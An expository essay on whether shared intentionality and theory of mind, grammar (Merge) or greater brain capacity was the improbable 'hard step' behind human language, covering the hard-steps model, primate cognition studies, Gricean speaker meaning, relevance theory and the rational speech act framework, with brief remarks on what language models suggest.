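# Shared intentionality and theory of mind as the hard part behind language

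## Hard steps in evolution and the social account of language

Humans are the only living species with full language. Other animals signal mostly about themselves and their current situation. Human language can refer to absent or imaginary things, and it uses a complex grammar to combine words that are arbitrary conventions. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) takes this description of human language from the biologist Eörs Szathmáry. The human line split from that of chimpanzees and bonobos about 6 million years ago, so anything language requires that those apes lack presumably arose later.

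Researchers disagree about what the hard part behind language was. Some linguists think it was grammar. Others, many of them psychologists who compare children with apes, think it was a social change. In their view, human ancestors became willing to cooperate, able to attend to things together and good at reading one another's minds, and grammar came later and more easily. The dispute also raises a question about luck, because some evolutionary changes happen readily once conditions are right, while others may be so improbable that they never happen on most planets. A small mathematical model helps estimate how many of these improbable changes could have happened in the human line.

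### The hard-step model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the Earth took a little under 5 billion years to produce humans, while the Sun's stable lifetime is about 10 billion. Nuclear fusion in a star and natural selection on a planet are unrelated, so there was no reason to expect the two figures to be so close. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) describes the three possibilities Carter considered. If intelligent observers typically evolve in far less time than a star lasts, humans should have found themselves on a much younger Earth. If they typically take about as long as a star lasts, that would be a coincidence. Carter chose the third possibility, that they typically take far longer. In that case nearly every star burns out first, and the rare planets that do produce observers tend to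 produce them late.

To explain why observers should take so long to evolve, Carter proposed that their evolution depends on hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary change so improbable that its expected waiting time exceeds the period in which a planet can support life. The waiting time for each step begins only when its prerequisites are in place. Carter suggested one or two such steps, and his candidates were the origin of the genetic code and what he called "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

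The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the logic with a lock-picking example in *The Great Filter* (1998), an essay on why the universe looks empty. Someone has to open five locks by trial and error, without remembering which combinations have failed. The first lock has one dial of ten numbers, the second has two dials, and so on up to five. The expected times to open them are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Many people try, each has one hour to open all five locks, and only those who succeed report back.

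*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes Hanson's figures for one such success: about 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two short times plainly belong to the two easy locks. The other three are all roughly a quarter of an hour, although their locks differ a hundredfold in difficulty. If one of these three locks were replaced with one that takes a million years to open on average, its time in the successful runs would still average between 0.2 and 0.3 hours.

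Suppose each step has a tiny constant chance *λ* of happening in any given year. Over a period much shorter than the expected wait, the step is almost equally likely to first happen in any year. The probability that a series of steps falls on a particular series of dates is then the product of their *λ*s, whatever the dates are. Among planets where every step happened in time, the *λ*s cancel, so all sequences of dates in the right order are equally likely. The dates are distributed like points placed at random on a timeline and then numbered from left to right.

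Hard steps are evenly spaced on average. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) gives a formula in which the *m*th of *n* hard steps comes on average at *m*/(*n* + 1) of the habitable period. Four steps on a planet that is habitable for 5 billion years would fall at about 1, 2, 3 and 4 billion years, with wide scatter. The formula can also be used to estimate the number of steps from the habitable time left after the last one. Humans appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period by current estimates, which fits four steps best. Larger numbers become steadily less likely. Hanson calculated that with seven steps and 1.1 billion habitable years left, only 21% of the planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as the Earth did.

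Observers cannot infer from their own existence that a step was easy. Shulman and Bostrom compare the hypothesis that most planets with life go on to produce human-level intelligence with the hypothesis that only one in 10^1000 does. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation that investigates its own past will find that evolution produced it. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reports the same result from a statistical model of the fossil dates. As the expected waiting times for the steps grow towards infinity, the probability of seeing the Earth's actual dates, given that observers exist, levels off above zero. The dates can therefore rule out very fast steps but not very slow ones.

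A second, independent origin would be much better evidence. Multicellular life arose more than 40 times, so it cannot have been astronomically improbable. Shulman and Bostrom apply the same test to animal minds. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved tool use and complex learning. That counts against a hard step between the first nervous systems and a crow's level of intelligence. No second case exists for the steps between a crow's level of intelligence and human language.

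### At most one hard step since the chimpanzee split

If hard steps occur at random times over billions of years, two of them will rarely fall within a few million years of each other. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude, with high confidence, that at most one hard step has occurred since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees.

An example shows how strong the inference is. Suppose that five hard steps were necessary and that the last of them fell within the past 6 million years. The other four lie at random over the roughly 4 billion years of life before the present. Each has a chance of 6 in 4,000, or 0.0015, of landing in the same window. The chance that at least one does is

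1 − (1 − 6/4000)^4 ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6%. The assumed total hardly matters. With two earlier steps in place of four the figure is 0.3%, and with seven it is about 1%.

Grammar and shared intentionality, the capacity at the centre of the social account, are both candidates for what happened in that window, but the calculation makes it unlikely that both were hard steps. If the social change was the improbable one, grammar should have followed fairly readily, and vice versa. An easy step can still have prerequisites, though. A species whose members have no wish to tell each other anything might never evolve grammar, even if grammar could be an easy step for a species whose members do.

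The inference has two gaps. It covers only what arose after the human and chimpanzee lineages split, so it excludes any older social abilities that the two share. It also counts separate events, so two capacities that arose together, each useless without the other, would count as one hard step. The literature on the model tends to count this way. Watson treats the whole combination of traits that separates humans from their close animal relatives as a single step, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat language and intelligence as one.

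The bound is also only an upper limit, so the model allows one late hard step or none. The last hard step could have been something much older, such as the origin of complex cells, with only easy steps between it and humans. Watson has a separate reason for counting a human step. He sees no fundamental obstacle to a technological species arising at any time in the last 500 million years, yet only one did. This is suggestive, but it rests on a single case.

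### Disputes over the model

Mills and colleagues, a group of Earth scientists and astrophysicists, doubt that there were any hard steps. Carter had assumed that only bad luck had delayed evolution. Mills and colleagues argue that the Earth was unfit for complex life for most of its history, mainly because it had too little oxygen, and that humans appeared late because the planet became habitable for them late.

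Mills and colleagues also question the inference that an event was improbable because it seems to have happened only once. It may have happened in other lineages that died out without leaving a trace. *Paulinella*, a small group of amoebae, acquired photosynthetic organelles between 90 and 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestor of algae and plants. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody today could tell that this had happened twice. In other cases, the first lineage to succeed may have prevented others from following by taking the available niche or changing the environment. Mills and colleagues think this could be true of humans too, since several hominin lineages may have been evolving similar intelligence before *Homo sapiens* shut them out.

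Critics of the hard-step model claim to have a testable alternative, not to have falsified it, and the model's defenders have answers. Watson accepts that there were long environmental delays and includes them in his model. With 1.5 billion years of enforced waiting after earlier steps, the best fit drops from four steps to between two and three, and he still counts the human step among them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ran a version in which intelligence could not begin to evolve until there was enough oxygen and there were vertebrates on land. More than 60% of the probability still fell on rates that would give intelligent life less than one chance in a trillion. That figure depends a good deal on their starting assumptions, which allow for enormously long waits. They acknowledge that the fossil dates fit long waits and extremely long ones equally well.

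The oxygen argument has little force for the last 6 million years, because the air had already been breathable for hundreds of millions of years. The ladder argument is more relevant to language. But the best-known rivals, the Neanderthals, were such close relatives of modern humans that they may have inherited whatever capacity for language they had from a shared ancestor, which would still count as one origin.

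Another objection, from philosophy, rests on the self-indication assumption, which holds that a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are many observers. There are more observers if intelligence evolves easily, so anyone who accepts the assumption should think extreme hardness very unlikely even before considering the fossil evidence. A serious drawback is that the same reasoning makes it practically certain that the universe is exceptionally large or infinite, whatever astronomers find. Shulman and Bostrom leave the matter open. They note that even on this assumption intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, which allows for a moderately hard step.

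If Mills and colleagues are right, neither grammar nor shared intentionality was a hard step. The conclusion that at most one of them was hard would still be true, but the conclusion that one of them was hard would be false. The second conclusion is therefore more open to doubt, and timing cannot show which of the two was the hard step.

### The social account in outline

Researchers who suspect a hard step in language have proposed different candidates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention merge, the mental operation of combining two items into a set, which lets grammar build phrases inside phrases. It might have needed a rare combination of gene variants. Prokopenko and colleagues treat language as a coordination problem, since a new word is useless until others interpret it the same way, and there is little point in learning to interpret words that nobody uses. They compare early cooperators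 to players in the stag hunt, a standard game in game theory. Two hunters can each catch a hare alone or a stag together, but hunting stag succeeds only if both do it. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are stable outcomes, so a population can keep hunting hare indefinitely. Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that the path to a shared code is narrow and that small disturbances push most populations off it. The difficulty they have in mind is less a long wait than a path that is easy to miss, and they don't estimate how likely a population is to follow it.

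A coordination problem of this kind would be easier for animals that already trusted and understood each other, which is roughly where the social account begins. The account has three ingredients. The first is theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict and explain what they do. The second combines joint attention and common ground. Joint attention is two individuals attending to the same thing while both are aware that they are doing so together, and common ground is what the partners in an interaction both know, and know that they both know. The third is the cooperative motive, the desire to help, inform or share with another person rather than only to get something from them.

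Two people painting a house can show all three without speaking. One holds up an empty tin. Her partner understands that she wants more paint, which takes theory of mind. He knows where to go because they both saw the spare paint in the van that morning, and each knows that the other saw it. He fetches it for her, although he has plenty of paint himself.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who has spent decades comparing young children with great apes, is the leading advocate of this account. He calls what joins the ingredients shared intentionality, the capacity and motive to form goals, attention and knowledge that belong to a "we" and that both partners know they share. His encyclopedia article *Shared Intentionality* (2025) traces the idea to philosophy. In the 1990s Michael Bratman asked what must happen in two people's minds for them to paint a house or cook a meal together rather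 than just work side by side. John Searle asked the question about whole groups, whose members make a piece of paper into money by collectively recognising it as money. Margaret Gilbert contributed the idea of joint commitment, in which two or more partners undertake to act together and each is entitled to hold the other to it. If one person says "Want to?" and the other says "Sure", either may complain if the other later wanders off. Tomasello uses "joint intentionality" for what individual partners share, as in Bratman's examples. He uses "collective intentionality" for what a cultural group shares through its conventions, norms and institutions, as in Searle's. A language is a set of conventions, so it falls under collective intentionality.

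At first, in the early 1990s, Tomasello and his co-workers thought that understanding other people's intentions set humans apart. The same hand movement can be giving, lending or returning, and a child who cannot tell which will struggle to learn words. Experiments then showed that some other primates understand more about goals and perception than researchers had thought, yet they do not collaborate or build up a culture as children do. In *Understanding and sharing intentions*, Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2004) concluded that "something additional" was necessary and proposed shared intentionality, which includes a motivation to share psychological states with others.

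Other researchers dispute that apes lack shared intentionality, and have published studies suggesting that chimpanzees and orangutans engage in joint attention, make joint commitments and communicate cooperatively. Tomasello replies that if apes had this capacity, it would be unclear why they have not created cultures like human ones. The dispute also affects the argument from timing, because a capacity that chimpanzees share probably predates their split from the human lineage and so could not be the late hard step. Proof that only humans have shared intentionality would not show that it was a hard step, since a trait can be unique without having been improbable.

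Shulman and Bostrom considered hard steps in evolution because of what they might imply for AI. If evolution needed extraordinary luck to get past some obstacle, engineers might find the same obstacle difficult, and a limit of one hard step since the chimpanzee split narrows down where that obstacle could lie. Developers train language models, which are neural networks, to predict text and then usually to follow instructions and act as an assistant or agent. These models easily write grammatical prose. If the rare change behind human language was social, the questions are how far the models have acquired theory of mind, common ground and cooperative motives from text written by humans, who have all three, and whether a step that was hard for evolution would be hard for AI at all.

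## Syntax or greater brain capacity as the decisive change

There are two main alternatives to the social account. Many linguists hold that the decisive change was a new mental operation for building sentences, and that apes already had most of the other abilities language needs. Other researchers think that human brains simply came to process more information, which led to both grammar and mind-reading, and that no special new ability appeared.

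### Merge and unbounded structure

Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002), in *The Faculty of Language*, distinguished a broad faculty of language from a narrow one. The broad faculty includes the systems for perceiving and producing speech or signs, those for concepts and intentions, and the computation that connects them. The narrow faculty is the computation alone. They proposed that it consists of recursion (applying an operation to its own output) and its links to the other systems, and that nothing else in language is unique to humans. They put theory of mind in the broad faculty and cited experiments suggesting that chimpanzees have a rudimentary form of it. Humans would then differ from apes in mind-reading only by degree, whereas Tomasello thinks the important difference is social.

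The basic operation in Chomsky's theory is Merge, and the set it forms from two elements can itself be an element in a larger set. The sentence "Boys ate the apples" takes three applications:

- {the, apples}
- {ate, {the, apples}}
- {boys, {ate, {the, apples}}}

Repeating the operation gives "Mary thinks that boys ate the apples", then "John says that Mary thinks that boys ate the apples", and so on. A speaker can always make a sentence longer by putting "Mary thinks that" in front of it, so one operation and a finite vocabulary yield infinitely many sentences.

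Merge can also reuse something already inside a set. Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2014), in *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, give the example "Guess what boys eat". Merge first builds {boys, {eat, what}} and then combines that set with the "what" inside it, giving {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. The speaker pronounces only the first "what", but the listener has to understand it as the thing eaten too, an effect linguists call displacement.

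### Thought before communication

Berwick and Chomsky (2016) argue in *Why Only Us* that language arose as a tool for thought and that people only later used it to communicate. One of their reasons is that people use language mostly inside their own heads. Another is that displacement, which follows automatically from Merge, makes sentences harder for a listener to interpret. That would be odd in a system that evolved for communication.

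The theory also explains how the change could have benefited the first speaker, which avoids the coordination problem that Prokopenko and colleagues describe. In a passage that *Wandering tales* quotes, Chomsky imagines one individual, Prometheus, whose brain was rewired. Prometheus would have gained nothing from a change that helped only in conversation, since nobody else could have understood him, but he would have benefited at once if it helped him to plan and reason.

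The argument from present use is weak. When people talk to themselves, they mostly use languages they learned from others, and what a trait does today may not be what it evolved to do. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* is sympathetic to the theory and accepts a sudden origin, but it objects that a separate later stage for speech is an odd complication in a theory meant to be simple.

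### Whether a single mutation could have done it

Bolhuis and colleagues think that language appeared suddenly. They date anatomically modern humans to about 200,000 years ago, and the oldest undisputed symbolic objects, such as pierced shell beads, are about 100,000 years old. Berwick and Chomsky conclude that there was too little time for more than one relevant mutation to arise and spread.

de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested that inference. They granted the assumptions behind it: a window of about 100,000 years, an effective population of at most 15,000, and a mutation that helped its first carrier to think. They then separated the chance that such a mutation occurs from the chance that it spreads to everyone.

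Suppose that carriers have 1 + *s* times as many offspring as others. In a population of this size, the formula that de Boer and colleagues use for the chance of spreading from one carrier is very close to

1 − e^(−2*s*/(2 + *s*)).

A mutation that doubles the number of offspring (*s* = 1) has a 49% chance of spreading, compared with 9% for one that increases the number by 10% (*s* = 0.1). In the model, however, the fraction of beneficial mutations with an advantage of at least *s* is e^(−30*s*), which is about 5% for an advantage of 10% but only about one in 10 trillion for a doubling. The larger mutations are therefore about 500 billion times rarer, which far outweighs their fivefold greater chance of spreading. In simulations, a total gain equal to a doubling came from several mutations, usually including at least one with an advantage of between 10% and 40%.

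The figure of 30 comes from a small set of measurements on viruses. De Boer and colleagues rounded it in the direction that makes large mutations more likely, but nobody knows how well it applies to humans. The result also depends on how large an advantage Merge gave. For an advantage of 20%, the same formula gives about one beneficial mutation in 400, which is no great obstacle. The objection is therefore strong against a single mutation with an enormous effect but much weaker against one with a moderate effect.

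A deeper problem is that the comparison assumes evolution could have reached the same result in smaller steps. If it could not, a single very improbable mutation would be a hard step, and its improbability would not count against it. The dispute then depends on whether Merge could have evolved in parts.

Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, argue that even if an operation is simple, building a brain that can perform it may take many genetic changes. They point out that half of such an operation is hard to imagine, but so is half-bipedalism, and nobody infers from this that walking upright came from one mutation. They also sketch a possible two-step history, in which ancestors could first combine separate elements and only later reuse an element from inside a set.

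In reply, Berwick and Chomsky (2019) reject the two-step history in *All or nothing*, arguing that each proposed half-version is Merge with an extra restriction and so is more complicated than Merge itself. But they concede that formal simplicity does not settle the number of evolutionary steps, and that many steps came before Merge. Merge could therefore have started working all at once after a long series of ordinary mutations, in which case its sudden appearance would not be evidence that it was improbable.

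Some linguists doubt that there is a single operation to explain. Jackendoff and Pinker (2005) prefer a theory in which the ability to combine is spread across words and constructions, and they find it more plausible that such a system evolved.

### Combined calls in wild bonobos

If other apes combine meaningful signals, part of the capacity for grammar may be older than the human line. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, looked for compositionality, the combination of meaningful elements into larger meaningful structures. In trivial compositionality, the meanings add up, so a tall cook is both tall and a cook. In nontrivial compositionality, one element modifies the other, so a bad cook is someone who cooks badly but may be a good person.

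Smithsonian Magazine's *There Might Be Something Human in the Way Bonobos Communicate* reports that researchers recorded 700 vocalisations at the Kokolopori reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and noted the context of each. They then compiled a kind of dictionary of the calls using distributional semantics, a linguistic technique that infers a word's meaning from the contexts in which people use it. This let them compare the meaning of a combination with the meanings of its parts. They found four compositional structures, three of them nontrivial. In an example from IFLScience's *Scientists Listened to Bonobo Calls and Found Remarkable Similarities With Human Language*, a bonobo gives a soft peep before a whistle in tense social situations, such as when it drags a branch in front of the group.

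The method does not show what the calls mean to bonobos. A former supervisor of two of the researchers told Science Media Centre Spain that the researchers had inferred the meanings from context, and that someone would eventually have to ask the bonobos. Playback experiments could do this by testing whether bonobos react differently to a combination than to its parts.

The study also does not show recursion. A pair of calls resembles a single application of Merge, but the theory requires Merge to apply again to its own output. The bonobo result therefore weakens the claim that only humans combine meanings in a nontrivial way, but not the claim about unbounded structure. The University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls* infers that human ancestors were already combining calls at least 7 million years ago. That would rule out simple compositionality as a late hard step, provided humans and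 bonobos inherited it from a shared ancestor rather than evolving it separately.

### Greater capacity without a special module

Human brains are about three times as large as those of great apes. The psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argued in 2024 that human intelligence came from a general expansion in the capacity to process information, and that this difference confounds comparisons that seem to reveal special human abilities. In their view, more memory, attention and learning capacity meant the same basic machinery could handle rules and abstractions previously out of reach. They do not think evolution added a module for grammar or for understanding other people.

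A difference of degree in memory could look like a difference of kind. In "The cat the dog chased escaped", a listener has to keep the cat in mind until the last word. Most people lose track if the sentence becomes "The cat the dog the boy owned chased escaped", although its grammar follows the same rule. An animal with less memory might fail at the first sentence, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it lacked recursion.

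If greater brain capacity was the decisive change, there may have been no late hard step, because natural selection can enlarge a brain gradually. Bolhuis and colleagues object that nobody has shown that brain size is relevant to whether an extinct human relative had language. The capacity account also has to explain why adult brains use largely separate networks for language and for thinking about other people's thoughts.

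The best-known test of the idea predates Cantlon and Piantadosi's paper. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, reasoned that if humans simply had more general intelligence, young children should beat apes by similar margins on physical and social problems. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing tools. The social tasks included copying a solution, understanding pointing and following someone's gaze. The table gives the average proportion of correct responses.

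| Scale | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical, overall** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social, overall** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Much of this contrast comes from the social learning scale, which had only three trials. Without it, the social averages would be about 69% for children and 49% for chimpanzees, which halves the gap. Those trials also measured whether the subject used the demonstrator's method. Herrmann and colleagues later explained that apes often preferred to solve the problem their own way, so the chimpanzees' score of 10% partly reflects that preference.

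The equality on causality is fragile too, because it depends on a single trial of using a stick to reach a reward, where chimpanzees scored 74% and children 23%. On the other three causal tasks the children did better, averaging 80% against 63%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's mental states as a special case.

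Critics have focused on the testing conditions. de Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, point out that the children sat with a parent, received spoken instructions and interacted with a member of their own species, while the apes were alone and confined, heard no instructions and interacted with a human. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* similarly criticizes many such comparisons, and notes that physical barriers lower dogs' performance.

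Herrmann and colleagues replied that most of these differences applied to the physical tasks as well, so only the experimenter's species could explain a gap confined to the social tasks. Where possible, they had chosen tasks on which earlier studies found that apes did about as well with humans as with other apes. The children were also shyer than the apes, and shyness did not predict social scores. This answers the objection that the apes were simply uncomfortable, but bars or missing instructions could still matter more when the subject has to attend to a person than when it has to watch a cup.

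Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 13 macaques and 5 baboons. The monkeys' results were largely similar to those of apes, despite their smaller brains. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only on spatial understanding and tool use, not on any of the social tasks. This fits poorly with a simple link between brain size and ability, but the sample was small, and Schmitt and colleagues warn that tasks designed around human skills may hide differences between other species.

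The results are evidence against the idea that children aged two and a half are equally far ahead of chimpanzees in everything. They are weaker evidence for a separate social ability, because the children had already been talking for about a year and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. A defender of the capacity account can argue that greater general capacity helped the children learn language, and that a year of conversation then improved their social skills.

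### Predictions about language models

Language models learned grammar from text as developers increased model size and training data, without building in Merge. On the syntax-first account, one would expect such a system either to fail at grammar or to learn it very differently from a child. Since the models write fluent, grammatical prose, defenders of the account argue that they learn grammar very differently from children.

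They often point to impossible languages, which are artificial languages with rules that no human language uses. One rule might put a tense marker exactly four words after the verb. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues that language models easily learn patterns based on linear order, which children cannot learn. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) adds that models need many orders of magnitude more language data than children.

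Experiments on whether language models learn possible languages more easily than impossible ones have had mixed results. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025) cites evidence that models learn English more efficiently than impossible variants of it. Critics answer that one of these variants, randomly shuffled English, has no structure to learn, and that in another study models did not distinguish ordinary English from English written backwards. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) points out that linguists still lack a solid theory of what is impossible in human grammar, which makes these results hard to interpret.

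Even if language models learn quite differently from children, their success shows that a general learner can acquire usable grammar from enough examples. Grammar may still have been hard to evolve, since the first speakers had no text to learn from.

The capacity account predicts that larger models will improve at social reasoning as well as grammar, with no special social component. The social account predicts that grammar will be the easier part, and that models may still have trouble establishing common ground or lack a cooperative motive of their own. Good social performance would not decide between the two accounts, because models learn from text by people who already cooperate and infer one another's mental states. A persistent social weakness in models with excellent grammar would favour the social account.

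## How listeners work out what a speaker means

Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, contrast two models of communication. In the code model, a communicator encodes a message in a signal, and the audience decodes it with an identical copy of the code. This is a natural way to think about understanding a sentence, since grammar and vocabulary form a code. In the inferential model, the communicator provides evidence of what she intends to convey, and the audience infers her meaning from it. Her words are part of that evidence but rarely all of it.

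If communication is mostly decoding, the main things that had to evolve were grammar and vocabulary, but if it is mostly inference, human ancestors had to be able to work out one another's intentions before a code was much use to them.

### One gesture, many messages

Pointing involves almost no code, so the gesture conveys little by itself. In *Communicating Without Conventions* (2021), Tomasello gives the example of a customer in a bar who catches the bartender's eye and points to his empty glass. The customer could be pointing at the glass, its colour or a crack in it, but the bartender understands that he means its emptiness and wants a refill. If he and the bartender were friends who went to Alcoholics Anonymous together, the same gesture might mean that he had managed an hour in a bar without a drink.

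Infants of 14 and 18 months already use what they have just been doing with someone to interpret that person's pointing. In an experiment by Liebal and colleagues (2009), which Tomasello describes, infants picked up toys with an adult and put them in a basket. When the adult stopped and pointed at another toy, the infants put it in the basket too. In a second condition, the infants had been tidying up in the same way, but an adult who had taken no part came in and pointed at the toy. These infants did not put it away, and mostly seemed to take the gesture as an invitation to look at the toy together.

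People understand pointing in situations they have never met before, so rescuing the code model by adding context to the code would require an endless list of entries. For example, pointing at a toy during a clean-up would need one entry, and pointing at it at other times would need another.

### Grice's analysis of speaker meaning

In *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1957) tried to define what a speaker does when she means something. He first set aside the sense in which spots mean measles, which applies only if the patient really has measles. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has made a mistake, because somebody meant something by them. Grice reached his definition of this second sense by testing simpler ones against counterexamples.

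Grice held that a person means something by an act only if she intends it to make someone believe something and intends that person to recognise this intention. The second condition rules out cases like that of a murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene. He intends the detective to form a belief, but we would not say that he has told the detective anything, and his plan works only if his intention stays hidden.

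A person can intend someone to believe something, and to see that intention, without telling them so. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, intending her to believe that John is dead and to see that he intends this. But Herod has only shown her that John is dead, because the head would convince her whatever she thought of his intentions. Grice compares showing a man a photograph of his wife with a lover to drawing him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he found it by accident. The drawing would do so only if he realised that someone was trying to inform him and not just doodling.

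A speaker therefore means something by an utterance if she intends

1. the utterance to produce an effect in an audience,
2. the audience to recognise that intention, and
3. this recognition to help produce the effect.

The effect a speaker intends can be an action as well as a belief. Someone who gets a greedy visitor to leave by throwing a banknote out of the window has not meant anything by it, but someone who points to the door has. Grice also required that recognising the speaker's intention give the audience a reason to respond, not merely cause a response. If a man blushed automatically whenever he recognised a certain grunt, the grunt would not mean that he should blush.

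This definition doesn't mention words, so it covers the customer's pointing as well as a spoken order for whisky. It also treats what a speaker means on one occasion as more basic than what a word means in general.

### Relevance theory

The definition describes what listeners have to recover but not how they do it. Grice later proposed that listeners expect speakers to cooperate by following certain maxims: be truthful, be relevant, be clear, and say as much as is needed and no more. When a speaker seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for a further meaning that would make sense of the remark. Grice called what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words an implicature. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, by Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), includes an example set in a coffee shop, where Leslie asks Jane who the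 man with her last night was and Jane replies that the latte is unbelievable. Leslie can conclude that Jane does not want to discuss it.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson replaced Grice's maxims with a single idea, relevance. An utterance's relevance, as they define it, increases with the number of useful conclusions a listener can draw from it and decreases with the effort needed to draw them. Someone who openly asks for attention implies that the message will be worth the effort. The listener therefore tries the interpretations that come to mind most easily and stops at the first that is relevant enough. Leslie learns more from the remark if it is a refusal than if it is only an opinion about coffee.

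Sperber and Wilson call this kind of communication ostensive, because the communicator openly shows that she intends to convey something. In *Beyond Speaker's Meaning* (2015), they argue that a theory of communication should cover many acts that Grice's definition of speaker's meaning leaves out. On their view, openly showing someone evidence can be communication even if the evidence would be convincing by itself.

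However, relevance to the listener cannot explain every case by itself. Tomasello adapts an example of theirs in which a friend points across a park towards an ice-cream seller, a jogger and William, the listener's secret lover. William matters most to the listener, but the friend does not know about him, and the two friends have often talked about how much they love ice cream. The listener therefore looks for what is relevant within their common ground and takes the friend to mean the ice-cream seller.

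### Request, inform and share

Tomasello's cooperation model separates two intentions behind a gesture. The referential intention is to get the other person to attend to something, such as the fact that the glass is empty. The social intention is to get the other person to do, know or feel something as a result. In the clean-up experiment, infants identified the same toy in both conditions but inferred different social intentions.

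In this model, people communicate from three basic motives. They request help, as the customer does. They inform others of things useful to them, as when someone points to a paper a stranger has dropped. They also share feelings and attitudes, as when an infant points at a clown and squeals with delight. Tomasello dates all three to around the first birthday, before infants have much language.

These motives help explain why recognising an intention has any effect. If a landowner tells a walker he would like her to leave, the remark works as a request only if she cares what he would like. If she tells him his gate is open, he has reason to believe her only if he assumes she is trying to help. This trust also makes lying possible. The more understanding two people share, the less they have to express. When a dentist holds out her hand without a word, for example, her assistant may still pass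 her the right instrument.

Tomasello adds that apes searching for hidden food do not understand when a person helpfully points to the right bucket, although they infer that the bucket contains food when a person competing with them reaches for it. Since apes can evidently reason about goals, he attributes their difficulty with pointing to the cooperative structure of the message.

The model is more convincing as an account of how human communication normally works than of what a listener needs in order to understand a speaker. A listener with no wish to help could still learn that speakers are usually truthful and relevant, and use this to interpret them. A cooperative motive may therefore have been necessary for such communication to evolve, even if not everyone who understands it needs one.

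### Why inference may have come before linguistic codes

The cognitive scientist Thom Scott-Phillips argued in 2014 that ostensive communication had to come before linguistic codes. In his account, most animal signals cannot work without a code, a match between a call and its response that either evolved or was learned by association. Humans can communicate ostensively without a code, for example with a gesture they have just made up, because the audience looks for an intention behind it. Language makes this kind of communication far more powerful.

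Tomasello reaches the same conclusion by asking how a group could acquire its first arbitrary signs. Its members could not have agreed on them, since that would already have required a powerful means of communication. One individual could not have established one alone either, because a convention works only if others share it. But a woman could have mimed digging to suggest that the group dig for tubers, and the others could have understood her because the gesture resembled the action. Children who knew nothing about digging might then have copied it as a signal for setting off somewhere. For them, the link between the gesture and its meaning would have been arbitrary, though nobody had intended to invent a convention.

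Listeners who can infer a meaning from context may understand a new sign the first time they meet it, which eases the coordination problem that Prokopenko and colleagues describe. Studies of deaf children suggest that such inference doesn't depend on a code. According to Tomasello, deaf infants with almost no access to a conventional language begin pointing at about the usual age, and some deaf children later invent rich systems of mime.

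The argument applies best to large, learned and flexible codes. Natural selection can produce a small fixed code without ostension, as it has in many animals. Some of the raw material for speech could therefore have been coded from the start. Even if the proposed order is right, it does not show that ostensive communication was unlikely.

### A worked example with two faces

In 2012, Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned this sort of inference into a calculation, now known as the rational speech act framework. Suppose a speaker wants a listener to pick out one of two faces. One has only glasses, and the other has glasses and a hat. The speaker may say just one word, "glasses" or "hat".

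A literal listener considers only whether the word is true of each face. "Glasses" is true of both, so this listener gives each a probability of 1/2. "Hat" is true of only one, which gets a probability of 1.

The next step is an imagined speaker who chooses words in proportion to how informative they are. A word's informativeness is the probability that the literal listener would give to the right face after hearing it. For the face without a hat, "glasses" scores 1/2 and "hat" scores 0, so she always says "glasses". For the face with a hat, "glasses" scores 1/2 and "hat" scores 1, and dividing each score by their total of 3/2 gives the probabilities in the bottom row.

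| Face the speaker has in mind | Probability of "glasses" | Probability of "hat" |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses only | 1 | 0 |
| Glasses and hat | 1/3 | 2/3 |

A pragmatic listener hears "glasses" and asks which face would have led this speaker to say it. If both faces were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the face without a hat a probability of

(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = (1/2) / (2/3) = 3/4.

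The listener gets the extra information from what the speaker did not say. If she had meant the face with the hat, she would probably have said "hat". If that word had not been available, the probability would have gone back to 1/2.

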